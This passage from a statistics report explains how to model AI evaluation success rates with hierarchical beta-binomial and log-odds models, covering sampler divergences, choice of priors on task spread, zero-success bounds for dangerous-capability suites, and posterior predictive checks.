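sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

where m is the mean of the log-odds and τ their standard deviation. Partial pooling still occurs, with more of it when τ is small, but no simple formula gives the weights.

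Writing the model with zᵢ instead of drawing ηᵢ directly from Normal(m, τ) is called a non-centred parameterisation. It describes the same distribution, but the sampler works with the zᵢ, whose prior scale is 1 whatever the value of τ. The beta distribution has no equivalent, because changing its mean and spread also changes its shape.

The log-odds form extends easily to more complicated evaluations. HiBayES, the framework of Luettgau and colleagues, builds on regressions of the type

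log(θ/(1 − θ)) = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ

where the Xs might stand for the AI system, the subject area or the amount of reasoning allowed. The coefficients can themselves be partially pooled, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with a common practice in which evaluators average the repeated attempts first and then run a t-test on the averages. Averaging removes the variation between attempts and tends to make conclusions overconfident. They recommend the hierarchical approach especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they regard conventional tests as unreliable.

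The mean log-odds is easy to misread because converting it to a probability does not give the average success probability. For Beta(0.25, 0.75), the log-odds have a mean of −3.1 and a standard deviation of 4.4. Under a normal distribution with these values, a typical task (z = 0) has a success probability of only 4%, although the average across tasks is about 25% (own arithmetic). To get pass@1, an evaluator must convert each task's log-odds to a probability before averaging.

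### Comparing the two models by simulation

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) compared the two models for optstop, a UK AI Security Institute software package that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The package has to refit its model many times during an evaluation without anyone watching, so a sampler that sometimes fails is a serious drawback.

Pilditch generated the data from a beta-binomial with κ = 10 and ten attempts per task, which should favour the beta model. The simulation crossed nine mean success rates, from 0 to 1, with three numbers of tasks (20, 50 and 100). Each of the 27 conditions had 25 replications, for 675 data sets in all. Both models used the same sampler settings, with 4,000 retained draws per fit.

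| True mean success rate | Absolute bias, log-odds / beta | Interval width, log-odds / beta | Divergences, beta relative to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.070 / 0.070 | 120 times as many |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.012 / 0.012 | 0.039 / 0.038 | 192 times as many |
| 0 and 1 | 0.007 / 0.005 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 9,206 times as many |

The two models gave practically the same estimates, and their intervals missed the true mean about equally often. They differed in how many divergences they produced, which are warnings that the sampler has failed to follow the posterior accurately. When the true rate was exactly 0 or 1, the beta model produced 73,646 divergences, or about one for every eight draws (own arithmetic), while the log-odds model produced eight in total.

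The beta model also had much lower effective sample sizes. Successive MCMC draws are correlated, so 4,000 of them contain less information than 4,000 independent draws. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would contain the same information. It fell as low as 7 for the beta model but stayed above 3,700 in every condition for the log-odds model. Seven independent draws are far too few to estimate the ends of a 95% interval. Pilditch therefore made the log-odds model the default.

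This is good evidence about the reliability of the samplers but weaker evidence that the choice of distribution never matters. All the conditions with varying tasks used κ = 10, or ρ = 0.09, while the running data, with ρ near 0.5, are much more spread out. Also, the comparison concerns the average success rate in one attempt, which depends little on the exact shape of the distribution near zero.

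The optstop version of the log-odds model also restricts log-odds to between −6 and 6 to keep the computation stable, so no task can have a success probability below about 0.25%. Under Beta(0.25, 0.75), a fifth of tasks lie below that floor. The restriction hardly affects pass@1, but at a budget of 1,000 attempts it would give every task, including an impossible one, at least a 92% chance of success (own arithmetic). An evaluator who uses this model to predict success at large budgets should remove or lower the floor.

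### Why the sampler has trouble with κ

Samplers that report divergences treat the posterior as a landscape and simulate a ball rolling across it in small steps. The point where the ball stops is the next draw. If the ground curves too sharply for the step size, the simulated path departs from the true one, and the software records a divergence. A few divergences may be harmless, but many in one region mean that the sampler is not covering that region properly, so the results may be biased.

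Pilditch attributes the beta model's divergences to the concentration parameter κ, which makes the posterior badly shaped when data are sparse or success rates are close to 0 or 1. With a mean of 25%, the formula for the spread gives the task probabilities a standard deviation of 31 percentage points if κ = 1 and 1.4 points if κ = 1,000 (own arithmetic), so sampler steps that suit the first case are much too long for the second. When the counts vary no more than chance would explain, κ values of 1,000 and 10,000 fit the data about equally well, so the sampler has to visit both the wide and the narrow regions.

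Rare successes cause a different problem. When α is close to zero, the density of θ has a sharp spike at zero. Stan and similar programs work internally with log-odds, where the spike becomes a very long tail. With α = 0.02, the density for a task with no successes falls by a factor of only 2.7 for every 50 units of log-odds (own arithmetic). The sampler then needs many steps to cross a region where the success probability is practically zero.

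Several changes can help:

- **Use the mean and κ as parameters.** Carpenter's tutorial declares these instead of α and β, which makes them easier to interpret and lets the evaluator set a separate prior on each. The tutorial also restricts κ to values above 1, which is harmless for baseball. For the running data it would exclude the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.95, so an evaluator who reuses the code should remove the restriction.
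- **Leave the task probabilities out of the sampler.** The beta-binomial formula has already averaged over them, so the sampler needs to handle only the mean and κ. The evaluator can draw each θ afterwards from its beta posterior. This removes the conflict between κ and the θs, although the data may still set no upper limit on κ.
- **Replace MCMC with a grid.** With two parameters left, the evaluator can compute likelihood times hyperprior on a fine grid of values and draw from the grid points in proportion. A grid has no divergences, but it must cover the whole plausible range of κ.
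- **Shorten the steps.** This is a common first response to divergences, and it slows the sampler down. Pilditch's simulation already used a setting that favours short steps, so it may not be enough.

The second and third options are available because the beta and binomial distributions combine into a closed-form formula. The log-odds model has no comparable formula and needs numerical integration instead. The beta model is therefore easy to fit reliably to a single set of counts like the running data. The log-odds model is the better choice when the analysis needs predictors or several levels of grouping. Evaluators who would rather not write out either model can use a later Stan vignette, which fits the tutorial's pooling models with the R package rstanarm.

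### Pooling in a trial of AI help for novices

The randomised biology trial from the previous section, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, shows what pooling can do in a dangerous-capability study. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

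The repeated units here are people rather than attempts by an AI system. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, so a recorded success means at least one success over the whole trial. The outcome is therefore closer to pass@k, with k varying from person to person, than to pass@1.

Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. These counts are too small to estimate the effect of AI help precisely. The results for single tasks were also uncertain. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without, ranged from 0.85 for molecular cloning to 1.58 for measuring RNA. The 95% interval for measuring RNA ran from 0.57 to 4.43.

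After seeing these results, the research team fitted four Bayesian regression models to all five tasks together. Two models used the totals for each task, and two used data from individual participants and allowed their skill to vary. Each pair had an independent version and a partially pooled version. Cross-validation favoured the partially pooled model for individual participants.

For a new task of the same general kind, that model gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI help raises the success rate. The estimate is compatible with anything from a small reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. It makes very large effects unlikely, which the data from a task such as RNA measurement could not do alone.

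The other three models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. The pooled estimate is therefore fairly robust to the choice among these four models, but they all use the same five tasks, and the estimate depends on treating those tasks as a sample from a wider class of laboratory tasks. Five effects provide very little information about how much effects vary between tasks, so the width of the interval for a new task depends partly on the prior for that variation.

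## Choosing the prior for the spread between tasks

A full Bayesian fit needs a hyperprior with two parts, one for the mean success probability and one for the spread between tasks. The prior on the spread usually matters more. All 120 attempts in the running data help estimate the mean, and replacing a uniform prior on it with Beta(0.5, 0.5) moves the estimate by only about one percentage point (own arithmetic). The spread must be estimated from just 12 tasks, which is why the likelihood interval for κ was so wide.

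κ also determines how far the model pulls a task with no successes towards the others. Such tasks have the most to gain from a larger attempt budget, so a prior that hardly affects pass@1 can change a forecast for 100 attempts considerably.

### Priors on κ

The four priors below all treat the mean as uniform between 0 and 1. They differ in the density they give κ.

| Prior | Density of κ | Implied belief |
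|---|---|---|
| (α + β)^(−5/2) | proportional to κ^(−3/2) | Small κ is favoured, with no lower limit |
| Flat on log κ | proportional to 1/κ | Every tenfold range of κ is equally likely |
| Uniform on ρ | 1/(1 + κ)² | κ is as likely to be below 1 as above it |
| Exponential on α and β, rate λ | λ²κe^(−λκ) | κ averages 2/λ and is rarely much smaller |

The first prior comes from *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a textbook by Gelman and colleagues, which uses it for tumour rates in groups of rats. *You won’t believe these stunning transformations* (2015) describes how the book works with the mean and with (α + β)^(−1/2), which approximates the standard deviation. A uniform density on those two quantities becomes (α + β)^(−5/2) when rewritten in terms of α and β. Stemmler (2020) explains in *Reparameterizing probability density functions and rat tumors* that this change of variables helps to find a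 workable prior where a standard uniform one gives an improper posterior, whose total probability is infinite.

The textbook prior is improper because its density grows too fast as κ approaches zero. The posterior is still proper if at least one task has both successes and failures, as six tasks do in the running data. If the system had always solved three tasks and never solved the other nine, the posterior would also be improper.

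A flat prior on log κ fails at the other end, where κ is large. Its density is proportional to 1/κ, which has infinite area as κ grows, and the likelihood levels off at its value for one shared success rate instead of falling to zero. The posterior is therefore improper for any data set unless the evaluator sets an upper limit on κ. This problem may not show up in software output. For the running data, the likelihood at very large κ is about three billion times lower than at the best fit (own arithmetic), so a sampler would probably never reach that region and its output would look normal.

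A uniform prior on ρ avoids both problems. It puts a quarter of the probability on κ below 1/3 and a quarter on κ above 3, so it is a reasonable default when the evaluator has no information about the spread.

The exponential priors are proper too, but their rate must be chosen carefully. Longjohn and colleagues used a rate of 1/10,000 for both α and β to allow a wide range of values. This gives κ a prior mean of 20,000 and a probability of about one in two million of being below 10 (own arithmetic). The prior did little harm on their benchmark, where every task had at least 711 test items. In an agent evaluation with ten attempts per task, the same prior amounts to near-certainty that all tasks are equally hard.

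In the running example, the data are informative enough to outweigh most of the difference between the priors. The posterior median of κ is about 0.7 with the textbook prior, 0.9 with the uniform prior on ρ, and 1.6 with the exponential priors. If the data are instead three successes on three different tasks, the prior determines the result. The posterior probability that ρ exceeds 0.1 is then nearly two thirds with the uniform prior on ρ, but less than one in a million with the exponential priors (own arithmetic).

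### Priors on the spread in log-odds

If the model uses normally distributed log-odds, the spread is their standard deviation, τ. Three common priors for it, each with scale s and defined for τ > 0, are:

- half-normal, with density proportional to exp(−τ²/2s²)
- exponential, with density proportional to exp(−τ/s)
- half-Cauchy, with density proportional to 1/(1 + τ²/s²)

The half-normal, exponential and half-Cauchy priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to large spreads. A spread of τ = 4.4 matches Beta(0.25, 0.75). With s = 1, the probability that τ is at least this large is about 1 in 90,000 for the half-normal, 1.2% for the exponential and 14% for the half-Cauchy (own arithmetic).

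Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation or, when there are few groups, a half-t prior such as the half-Cauchy. He warns against inverse-gamma priors on the variance, which analysts often chose because they were supposed to be uninformative. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default when a proper prior is necessary.

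*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found in simulations that half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors in most settings. Inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

An evaluator should check how the half-Cauchy affects success probabilities before adopting it. With a mean log-odds of 0 and τ = 20, about 82% of tasks have a success probability below 1% or above 99% (own arithmetic). A half-Cauchy with s = 1 puts about a 3% probability on τ above 20.

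The optstop package uses Normal(0, 1.5) for the mean log-odds and Exponential(1) for τ. Pilditch describes the prior on the mean as weakly informative, since it puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%. This assumption is mild for an ordinary benchmark but strong for a dangerous-capability suite that the system may rarely solve, because it gives only about a 0.1% probability that a typical task has a success rate below 1% (own arithmetic).

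The package has a separate safeguard for rare successes. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval width by five before checking whether the estimate is precise enough to stop the evaluation. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the evaluation stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, the evaluation continued to 910 attempts and the estimate was 0.8%. Chance may explain part of the first overestimate, but a prior centred on 50% also pulls the estimate upward.

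### Simulating task sets from the prior

Few people can judge a density for κ or τ by looking at it. A prior predictive check turns the prior into simulated task sets, which a domain expert can assess:

1. Draw a mean and a spread from the hyperprior.
2. Draw 12 task success probabilities from the resulting distribution.
3. Count the tasks with a success probability below 1%.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and look at the distribution of the counts.
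5. Ask someone who knows the tasks, but has not seen the results, whether such task sets are plausible.

The averages below were calculated for this report and are for sets of 12 tasks. The log-odds priors all use a Normal(0, 1.5) prior on the mean, and the two priors on κ use a uniform one.

| Prior on the spread | Average number of tasks below 1% |
|---|---|
| Half-normal on τ, scale 1 | 0.1 |
| Exponential on τ, scale 1 (optstop) | 0.2 |
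| Half-Cauchy on τ, scale 1 | 0.7 |
| Exponential on α and β, rate 1/10,000 | 0.1 |
| Uniform on ρ | 2.6 |
| For comparison: Beta(0.25, 0.75) | 3.4 |

With optstop's default prior, only about one simulated set in 40 contains three or more tasks with success rates below 1%. An expert who has assembled a suite of difficult cyber tasks would probably reject that prior. For school-level reading questions, the same expert might find it reasonable and the uniform prior on ρ too pessimistic.

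The average number of tasks with success rates below 1% can be misleading on its own. Under the exponential priors on α and β, that average is 0.1 per set, similar to the half-normal's. But about one set in 100 has all 12 tasks below 1% and nearly all the others have none, and no expert would expect task sets to be that uniform.

The check also catches coding errors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a gamma prior for κ in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, and warn that some software expects the gamma's second parameter as a rate and some as a scale. If that parameter is 0.1, confusing the two turns a prior mean of 30 into 0.3 (own arithmetic), and the simulated task sets would look obviously wrong. Improper priors cannot be checked this way because nobody can draw random values from them.

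Some analysts require α to be at least 1, which removes the spike at zero and makes sampling easier. This restriction calls for caution because it rules out a large group of very hard tasks before the evaluator has seen any data. With a mean of 25%, at most 3% of tasks could then have a success probability below 1%, compared with 28% under Beta(0.25, 0.75). Under Beta(1, 3), the most spread-out distribution still allowed, the expected number of tasks without a success in ten attempts is 2.8 (own arithmetic), whereas the running data have five.

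### No successes in ten attempts

Suppose a task has no successes in ten attempts and the evaluator wants to know the chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts. With a Beta(α, β) prior for the task, the answer is

1 − B(α, β + 110) / B(α, β + 10)

| Prior for the task | Prior probability that θ < 1% | Posterior mean of θ | At least one success in 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
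| Beta(0.25, 0.75), the running fit | 28% | 2.3% | 45% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 6% | 4.5% | 70% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1% | 8.3% | 90% |

The same ten failures lead to forecasts of 45% and 90%, depending on the prior (own arithmetic). The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for limiting the prior's influence, and optstop uses it as the minimum for single items. Neither the Jeffreys prior nor the uniform prior is neutral here, because both assign low probability to very hard tasks. The running fit gives a lower forecast because it uses the other 11 tasks, several of which also had no successes.

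Most of the difference comes from the value of α. After n failures, the probability of k more failures is roughly (n/(n + k))^α, so a smaller α makes continued failure more likely. The priors still disagree after more attempts if the forecast covers as many future attempts as have already been run. After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 16%, 29% or 50% under the three priors (own arithmetic). An evaluator who treats the task in isolation must therefore justify the choice of α, while one who fits the whole suite can estimate it, with the uncertainty described above.

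### No successes in the whole suite

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the system may fail all 120 attempts. The beta-binomial likelihood is then

[B(α, β + 10) / B(α, β)]¹²

When the data are 120 failures and no successes, the likelihood rises towards 1 as α approaches zero, whatever the value of β, so it has no maximum at any valid pair of parameters. Maximum likelihood software stops at some tiny α that depends on its settings. Plugging that value into the posterior formula gives every task a success probability of practically zero with almost no uncertainty, which 120 failures do not justify.

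The evaluator can instead calculate an upper bound, the highest mean success rate at which 120 failures would still have a 5% probability. It depends heavily on κ (own arithmetic):

| κ | 95% upper bound on the mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Infinite (all tasks share one rate) | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| Approaching 0 (each task always or never solved) | 22% |

If all 12 tasks share one success rate, the 120 attempts count as 120 separate pieces of evidence. If the system always or never solves each task, the nine repeat attempts on each task add nothing, leaving 12 pieces of evidence. The bound for a single task is 26% because it is based on only ten attempts, and it applies to the success rate on that task, not to the average over the population.

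When every attempt fails, the data cannot determine which row applies, so a Bayesian result depends on the prior. The 95% upper bound on the mean is about 13.5% with uniform priors on the mean and ρ, but 2.4% with exponential priors of rate 1/10,000 on α and β. The textbook prior gives no valid posterior because no task has both successes and failures.

The prior on the mean also matters here. Under optstop's Normal(0, 1.5) prior, the posterior for the mean log-odds would peak at a success rate of about 1.5% even if all tasks were equally hard (own arithmetic). That rate corresponds to nearly two successes in 120 attempts.

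The bound would depend less on κ if the evaluation used more tasks with fewer attempts at each. With 60 tasks and two attempts each, the bound is between 2.5% and 4.9% for any κ (own arithmetic). As in the earlier comparison of designs, extra tasks improve an estimate of the average more than extra repetitions do. If the suite is fixed, the evaluator should report the bound under more than one prior on the spread.

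### Priors from earlier models

Results from earlier AI systems can inform the prior, and Optstop lets the user centre the prior for the mean on a previous result. If an earlier evaluation found a 75% success rate, the prior mean of the log-odds becomes 1.1 instead of 0. Pilditch notes that a well-placed prior makes early estimates more accurate and can end an evaluation sooner.

If a new system is much more capable than its predecessor, a prior based on the older system lowers the estimate just when an evaluator most needs to notice the change. Pilditch answers this objection by arguing that the default prior is wide enough for 10 to 20 items to override a wrong centre when performance is moderate. This argument is less reassuring for a suite of 12 tasks with few or no successes.

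Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested informative priors on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 observations in each of four subject areas. When they centred the priors on the true success rates and used the correct weights for the areas, the error in the overall rate fell from 0.78 to 0.64 percentage points. They attribute the gain to the accuracy of the priors and expect it to disappear if the priors are wrong. With ten times as much data, the difference between informative and uninformative priors almost vanished.

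A safer approach is to use earlier results to set the prior on the spread but keep the prior on the mean wide. A more capable system should have a higher mean success rate, but its tendency to pass or fail a given task consistently may change less. Zhou and colleagues found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on coding problems, which would support a prior such as Beta(6, 2) on ρ. This prior puts 95% of its probability between 0.42 and 0.96 (own arithmetic). Coding results may not carry over to laboratory or cyber tasks, so repeated runs of an older system on the same 12 tasks would be better evidence.

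### Sets of priors

Longjohn and colleagues point out that prior knowledge can be difficult to elicit and express as a distribution. An evaluator who cannot defend a single prior can use a set of priors and report the range of results, an approach known as imprecise probability.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads three times in ten throws. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.36 for the probability of heads. They then vary both parameters from 1 to 3 and report that this mean ranges from 0.31 to 0.38. The full range is wider, from 0.29 with Beta(1, 3) to 0.43 with Beta(3, 1) (my calculation).

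Their model for AI systems has the same structure as the one here, with subject areas in place of tasks. The mean has a Beta(a, b) prior, κ has a gamma prior with shape c and rate d, and a, b, c and d may each vary within an interval. In their sensitivity analysis, a and b mainly moved the estimated success rate, while c and d mainly changed the width of the range. This is expected because each subject area contained only two benchmarks, which provide hardly any information about κ.

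Translating an expert's opinion into intervals can go wrong. In one of their examples, an assessor believes that the success rate is between 80% and 90%, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. They suggest a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. However, a = 8 with b = 4 gives a mean of 67% (own calculation), well below the assessor's range. The confidence range also implies a prior mean for κ between 30 and 100, which would make the tasks nearly alike. An assessor who is fairly sure of the average success rate may not believe that the tasks are so similar.

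A more basic objection is that the choice of the set's limits is as arbitrary as the choice of a single prior, and that a wide set gives a useless answer. If α can take any positive value, the forecast for a task with no successes in ten attempts ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%. Even with only the three priors in the earlier table, the forecast ranges from 45% to 90%.

A wide range of estimates across priors correctly shows how little the data have settled, which a single prior would hide. Someone deciding on safeguards can act on the upper end, much as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the lower end for claims of reliability. Prior predictive checks can also make the limits on the priors less arbitrary. The evaluator simulates task sets from each candidate prior and drops the priors whose simulations the domain expert rejects. If the remaining priors still lead to different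 decisions, the evaluation needs more tasks or more attempts.

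## Checking the fitted model against the data

A posterior predictive check simulates data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real counts. If the real counts are unusual among the simulated ones, some part of the model is wrong. The check is quick to run, but several common versions miss poor fits too often.

### Simulating counts from the fit

The steps for the running data are:

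1. Draw a mean and a concentration κ from their posterior.
2. Draw 12 task success probabilities from the resulting beta distribution.
3. Draw a count for each task from a binomial with ten attempts.
4. Compute the chosen statistics from the 12 simulated counts.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and find where the real values fall among the simulated ones.

The statistics used to check the model should relate to what the evaluator wants to know. The overall success rate is a poor check because almost any fitted model reproduces it. The number of tasks without a success is more useful, since those tasks determine how many more a larger attempt budget could solve. The number of tasks with only successes checks the other end of the distribution, and the variance of the success counts checks the overall spread.

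The simplest version skips step 1 and holds the parameters at the fit. For the running data, the expected values are then as follows (own arithmetic):

| Statistic | Observed | One shared rate of 25% | Beta(0.25, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a success | 5 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Tasks with ten successes | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.6 |
| Variance of the counts | 11.7 | 1.9 | 10.3 |

If all tasks shared one success rate, the probability that five or more would have no successes is about 0.03%. Under the beta fit, that probability is 71%, and the probability that at least one task has ten successes is 45%. The simulated variance has a standard deviation of 4.2, so the observed variance is well within the simulated range. The variance is the weakest of these checks because κ was chosen to match the spread of the counts.

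Drawing the parameters from their posterior widens the range of simulated data sets. As κ rises from 0.3 to 2.8 across its likelihood interval, the expected number of tasks without a success falls from 6.2 to 4.0. With uncertainty about the mean included, the standard deviation of the number of tasks without a success rises from 1.7 to about 2.4 (own arithmetic, using a normal approximation). The wider range makes the real data look less unusual, so a model is harder to reject with only 12 tasks.

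### New attempts or new tasks

Step 2 draws new tasks. Many analysts instead keep the 12 fitted task probabilities and simulate new attempts at the same tasks. This checks whether the binomial describes the attempts at each task, but it hardly checks the beta distribution, because each task's fitted probability already follows that task's own count.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly assumes that success probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1. Only the check with new tasks exposes the mistake. For 12 new tasks, the model predicts an average of 1.1 tasks without a success, and the probability of five or more is 0.3%. For new attempts at the original tasks, it predicts an average of 3.3 such tasks, and the probability of five or more is 19% (own arithmetic).

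Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, found the same problem in real data with almost the same structure as the running example. They fitted a beta-binomial to deaths after heart surgery on infants in 12 English hospitals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, 41 of 143 operations (29%) ended in death, compared with 11% at the other hospitals combined (own arithmetic). They used the highest death rate at any hospital as the test statistic. Simulating new operations at the same hospitals gave a p-value of 0.23, which does not suggest a problem. Simulating new hospitals, with the parameters held at their best fit, gave 0.03.

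### Why using the data twice makes the check lenient

The check uses the same data as the fit. An unusual task pulls the fit towards itself, so it looks less unusual than it is. Bayarri and Castellanos remove this effect with a partial posterior, which leaves the information in the tested statistic out of the fit. With this method, the p-value for the hospitals fell to 0.00.

They also simulated normally distributed data from 5 or 10 groups whose true means did not follow the assumed distribution. The ordinary check, with new observations from the same groups, almost never gave a p-value below 0.05. The partial posterior, the best method, did so in only 8% to 22% of data sets with 5 groups and 20% to 42% with 10, depending on the true distribution. A dozen tasks is also a small number of groups, so a check on success counts may often miss a wrong model too, though the exact rates may differ.

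In *Comment*, a reply to their paper, Gelman (2007) objects to the goal of rejecting false models at a fixed error rate. He argues that all models are wrong, so a check should show how the model differs from the data and whether the difference matters. He prefers graphs to p-values. He also points out that simulating new groups is itself a posterior predictive check, and the right one for the upper level of a hierarchical model. He would average over uncertainty in the parameters instead of holding them at the best fit.

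Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) reply in *Rejoinder* that checks can work better with the parameters held fixed. Fixing them ignores some uncertainty, which makes the simulated data less varied and partly offsets the leniency from using the data twice. Bayarri and Castellanos add that passing a check with little power to detect faults should give little confidence in the model. This matters most for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a p-value near 0.5 could easily be mistaken for confirmation. Gelman's advice is still useful when a check fails, because the evaluator must then judge whether the misfit is large enough to change the forecast.

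### Leaving out one task at a time

The evaluator can avoid most of the double use by testing each task against a model fitted to the others. Larsen and Lu (2007), in *Comment*, describe the procedure for any hierarchical model. For the running example, it becomes:

1. Remove one task and fit the model to the other 11.
2. Draw a mean and κ from that posterior, and then a success probability for the missing task.
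3. Simulate ten attempts at it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, compare the simulated counts with the real one, and move on to the next task.

Larsen and Lu applied this to five groups, four with means between 1.3 and 1.7 and one with a mean of 4.4. The ordinary check gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.40 for the unusual group. Leaving that group out of the fit lowered all the p-values to 0.007 or less.

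In the running data, the task with ten successes has the most influence on the fit. Without it, the maximum-likelihood estimates are a mean of 18% and κ = 2.0, compared with 27% and 0.95 for all 12 tasks. The probability of ten successes on a new task is 0.8% under the fit without it, compared with 4.9% under Beta(0.25, 0.75) (own arithmetic). Because the evaluator has made 12 such comparisons, a standard correction is to multiply the 0.8% by 12. This gives about 10%, so the task is no reason to reject the model.

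Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, suggest fitting the model to the full data to screen every unit, then refitting without the suspicious ones. They analysed the same hospitals using a model with normally distributed log-odds. Bristol's p-value was 0.23 against predictions for new operations at Bristol itself, 0.024 against predictions for a new hospital with Bristol still in the fit, and 0.002 against predictions for a new hospital with Bristol left out.

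They then divided all the hospital data by ten, which left Bristol with 4 deaths in 14 operations. The three p-values became 0.096, 0.068 and 0.056. With so few operations, even the strictest check was inconclusive. For the same reason, it is hard to identify a single odd task in an evaluation with ten attempts per task.

### Predicting later attempts from earlier ones

Another option is to fit the model to the first five attempts at every task and predict the next five. This is a small-scale version of forecasting for a larger attempt budget. It also provides some information about hard tasks. A task with no success in five attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in the next five under Beta(0.25, 0.75), compared with 45% under a uniform distribution.

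The data in the running example do not include the order of the successes, so the figures here are averages over every possible order. On average, 6.3 tasks have no success in the first half of their attempts, and 1.3 of those (21%, own arithmetic) have a success in the second half. This percentage is much closer to the prediction of the beta fit than to that of the uniform distribution. In a real test, the evaluator would use the recorded order and fit the model without the second half.

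Published summaries sometimes allow a similar check on more tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. They report pass@5 and also the probability that five attempts all succeed. A beta distribution matched to pass@1 and to the probability of five successes can be used to predict pass@5 (own arithmetic):

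| Agent | pass@1 | Five successes in five | pass@5 predicted | pass@5 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 56% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 77% | 76.2% |

Both predictions are too high, so there were more problems that these agents almost never solved than the beta implies. Elmore reports the opposite error, underestimation, for birth defects. Two agents tested on the same 500 problems cannot establish a general rule, but they show that the error can go either way.

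### Which unit to leave out when comparing models

In leave-one-out comparison, a model's score is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to each outcome when fitted to the rest of the data. A higher score is better.

The result depends on whether the evaluator leaves out single attempts or whole tasks. If one success is left out at a task with s successes in ten attempts, its predicted probability is

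(α + s − 1)/(κ + 9)

When κ is small, the result of this formula depends mostly on the other nine attempts, so the comparison mainly measures how well the model predicts another attempt at a task it has already been fitted to. If a whole task is left out, the prediction has to come from the distribution across tasks.

For the running data, Beta(0.25, 0.75) beats the uniform distribution by 1.7 when single attempts are left out and by 5.7 when whole tasks are left out, with both distributions held fixed. This comparison favors Beta(0.25, 0.75) because it was fitted to these counts. Refitting it without each left-out task would cut the 5.7 lead roughly in half (own arithmetic).

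Evaluators who want to generalise to new tasks should leave out whole tasks when they cross-validate. If the data file has one row per attempt, software that removes one row at a time will leave out only single attempts. The biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, chose its model by leave-one-out comparison. Only leaving out whole laboratory tasks would test its estimate for a new one. Gelman suggests cross-validating at both levels, with separate folds for groups and for observations within groups.

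### Attempts that share more than a task

AI systems vary considerably between identical runs, but this randomness does not violate the assumption that attempts are independent. Bjarnason and his co-authors tested three models with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. The success rate over all 500 problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's answers deterministic. *WatchPoint* (2026) likewise reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

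Attempts stop being independent when they share a cause that can vary, such as a faulty server or a cached answer. A fault that affects a whole run makes the overall success rate vary too much between runs. If runs are independent and there are m tasks, the standard deviation of that rate should be about

√[μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/m]

With the fitted beta distributions from the table above, the formula gives 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.2 for Devstral-2 (own arithmetic). Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.5 and 1.1, so there is no sign of a shared fault. The running data has only 12 tasks, so the expected value is 8.8 points, which is large enough that a moderate fault would be hard to notice.

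If a cache or shared session affects only one task, that task's attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which pushes the counts towards 0 and 10. The fitted κ is too small as a result, and repeated failures are taken as evidence of a hard task when they may all have the same accidental cause. The total count can't distinguish a hard task from a shared cause, so evaluators should record which attempts shared a session. For example, suppose a task has five successes in ten attempts, run in two sessions of five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five successes fall in the same session is 0.8% (own arithmetic).

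### Success rates that drift

A success rate may rise over the attempts if the system keeps notes, or fall if a website starts to block it. Total success counts don't show this drift. A task whose success rate rises from 0% in the first five attempts to 50% in the last five has a count variance of 1.25, compared with 1.875 for a constant 25% (own arithmetic). Drift therefore makes counts less variable than the binomial, so a test for overdispersion would not detect it.

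The evaluator should compare early and late attempts to check whether their order matters. If it doesn't, the first five attempts at each task in the running data should contain about 15 of the 30 successes, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A split of 11 and 19 would be a clear warning that order matters (own arithmetic). Tasks with 0 or 10 successes contribute nothing to this comparison.

A model with constant success rates will tend to underestimate what a larger budget achieves if later attempts do better, and to overestimate it if they do worse.

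### Near-duplicate tasks

Near-duplicate tasks are not exchangeable with the rest, because the evaluator has reason to expect them to have similar success rates. If the five tasks without a success in the running data were variants of a single task, the suite would have eight distinct tasks and an average success rate of 37.5% instead of 25% (own arithmetic).

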